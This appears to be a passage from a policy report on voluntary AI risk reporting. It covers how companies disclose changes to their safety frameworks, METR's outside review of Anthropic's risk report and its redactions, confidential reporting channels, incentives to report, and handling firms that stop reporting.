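The number of items in a changelog seemed to matter more than its length. Microsoft listed six items for 21 material changes and failed to identify 86% of them, while OpenAI listed 12 items for 42 changes and missed 57%. Only redlines, which mark every edit, left nothing out. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions but not for the largest, and its account of that revision failed to identify 58 of 86 material changes.

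Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Existing rules require less. California requires a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the EU code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy both with general remarks. The strict rate was 60% for three revisions before California's law took effect and 67% for five afterwards. That is too few revisions to judge the law, but the rates show no sign of improvement.

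Such a list would reveal new information even though the old and new texts were both public. Finding most of these changes would have required comparing two long documents line by line, which few readers would do. Some old texts have also disappeared. Anthropic's changelog for a separate compliance document describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them. A standard should therefore require companies to keep old versions online.

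Software can easily produce a redline, but important edits may be hard to find among trivial ones, so readers need the list as well. The duty should hardly affect who joins, because it applies only to firms that already have a framework. The main danger is that companies will write vaguer commitments from the start so that they have less to list.

### What an outside check can establish

A company can answer every question precisely and still mislead. In August 2026, Anthropic stated in a public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR had read, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a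 factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A fact-checker who saw only the public version would have found no error, since 1.97 is less than two. METR, which could compare both versions with other internal data, concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

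METR published that review on 5 November alongside a broader study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Its staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved about two and a half full-time people and 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

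The public cannot check that estimate. According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, while METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

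ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious argument when the danger under study is the speed of progress. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material would have interested only its competitors.

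Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. Even with complete access, METR had to use judgement because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its estimate from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method of analysis, so a second reviewer with the same files might have chosen a different headline figure.

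An outside reviewer can establish whether a company's public statement matches its private evidence and whether that evidence supports the conclusion. The reviewer is much less able to establish that the company handed over everything relevant, and can confirm only that the company searched properly for further incidents, not that it had none.

METR's record with Anthropic offers some reassurance that reviewers who depend on an invitation can still be critical. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In the May 2026 review, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with problems of sample size and framing. Anthropic later gave METR more access. But a company that expected a bad review could have avoided it by not inviting anyone.

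Cost is probably not the main obstacle. A review that takes two and a half people 11 weeks uses about 27 person-weeks, so an annual review of each of the 12 developers with a framework would occupy roughly seven full-time staff. Access is harder to get, and a scheme that required it would lose participants.

A more practical rule is to leave the review optional but make clear when a report hasn't had one. Bogen and colleagues recommend that participants state which parts of a report outsiders have audited, who audited them, when, and what they found. The scheme could also set terms in advance that let every reviewer disclose disagreements and redactions, as METR did. Redactions could expire after a year or two, once the developer has replaced the model.

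### Public and confidential readers

Readers need different information from these reports. A hospital choosing an AI system wants to know its limits and who is liable when it fails, while a government specialist wants the details of a weapons test. Eight of the first 24 Hiroshima participants wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as users of AI, and the rest took mixed approaches. Bogen and colleagues suggest that participants name their intended readers and provide a plain summary with technical annexes. This adds some writing but should not deter anyone from taking part.

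Several authorities may also want the same information. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney proposes a single standard for reporting under California and New York law and the EU code. It covers the weeks before release when companies run their most capable models internally and outsiders know least about those models. A shared form saves companies work, which should draw in firms that were already close to reporting. But a form built around existing duties may bring out little beyond what the law already requires.

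Some information should be shared only through a confidential channel. If a company's safeguards fail in 12 of 400 simulated attacks, the company can publish both numbers and disclose the method of attack only to a government institute. METR used a similar division in a study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It gave each company a private report and also released a public one. Each company could approve which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but had no editorial control over that report.

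Confidentiality should attract more firms and more candid answers, but it also lets companies file confidentially what they used to publish. A scheme can limit this by refusing confidential treatment for any kind of information the company has previously made public. It can also publish the date, subject and recipient of every confidential filing, so readers at least know the information exists.

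Whoever receives the reports takes on a security risk. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation holding the secrets of every leading developer would be a much more attractive target, and one serious leak could end the candid reporting it was set up to encourage. Confidential incident reports also raise the question of legal protection discussed earlier.

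### Rewards for reporting

Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large buyers could count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they award contracts, choose partners or hand out funding. This recommendation has no results yet, but the earlier disclosure model gives some idea of what to expect.

In that model, 80% of developers publish when publishing costs 0.1. A reward worth 0.04 cuts the net cost to 0.06, which lowers the cut-off score from 0.2 to 0.12, so 88% publish. Ten of every 11 rewarded developers would have published without the reward. This would make a cash subsidy poor value, but it hardly matters if the reward is a small advantage in bidding for a contract that the government would award anyway.

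The conditions for earning a reward matter as much as its size. If a company qualifies just by filing, it can submit a report that contains little information. Rewarding only facts that were not already public would give companies a reason to withhold facts until they file. Rewarding complete answers to the core questions avoids both problems, provided that an honest "no" or "no log" counts as complete.

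Procurement also strongly influences suppliers that depend on government contracts, but has almost no influence on developers that give their models away or sell mainly to consumers. If reporting helps those suppliers win contracts, they may soon feel they have to do it, even if the scheme is officially voluntary.

### Firms that stop reporting

By the end of November 2026, 44 organisations had filed at least one Hiroshima report, but nine of them had not filed that year. Anyone who counts the names on the OECD's site will therefore overestimate the number of current participants by about a quarter.

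The OECD encourages annual updates and can remove a participant for inaccurate answers. If it also removed firms that stop reporting, a place on the list would be more informative. But removals would lower the participant count, which organisers like to announce. That may be why voluntary programmes seldom expel anyone; Responsible Care expelled no one in its first decade. A firm unsure whether it can report every year may also decide never to start rather than risk public removal.

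If a firm stops reporting, the scheme should keep its old report rather than delete it, because the report is a baseline for judging anything the firm publishes later. After a reminder and a few months' grace, the scheme should mark the firm as lapsed and publish any reason it gives. A company that has stopped developing AI can say so, and readers can draw their own conclusions about one that gives no reason.

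A developer that never joined the scheme can't be removed from it, but the organiser can publish the list of companies it invited and how each replied, as the Transparency Index team did in 2025. This takes little effort and puts some pressure on prominent companies that prefer to go unnoticed. It works best when the invitation asks for something specific, because "declined to state whether it ran this test" is more awkward for a company than "did not participate".
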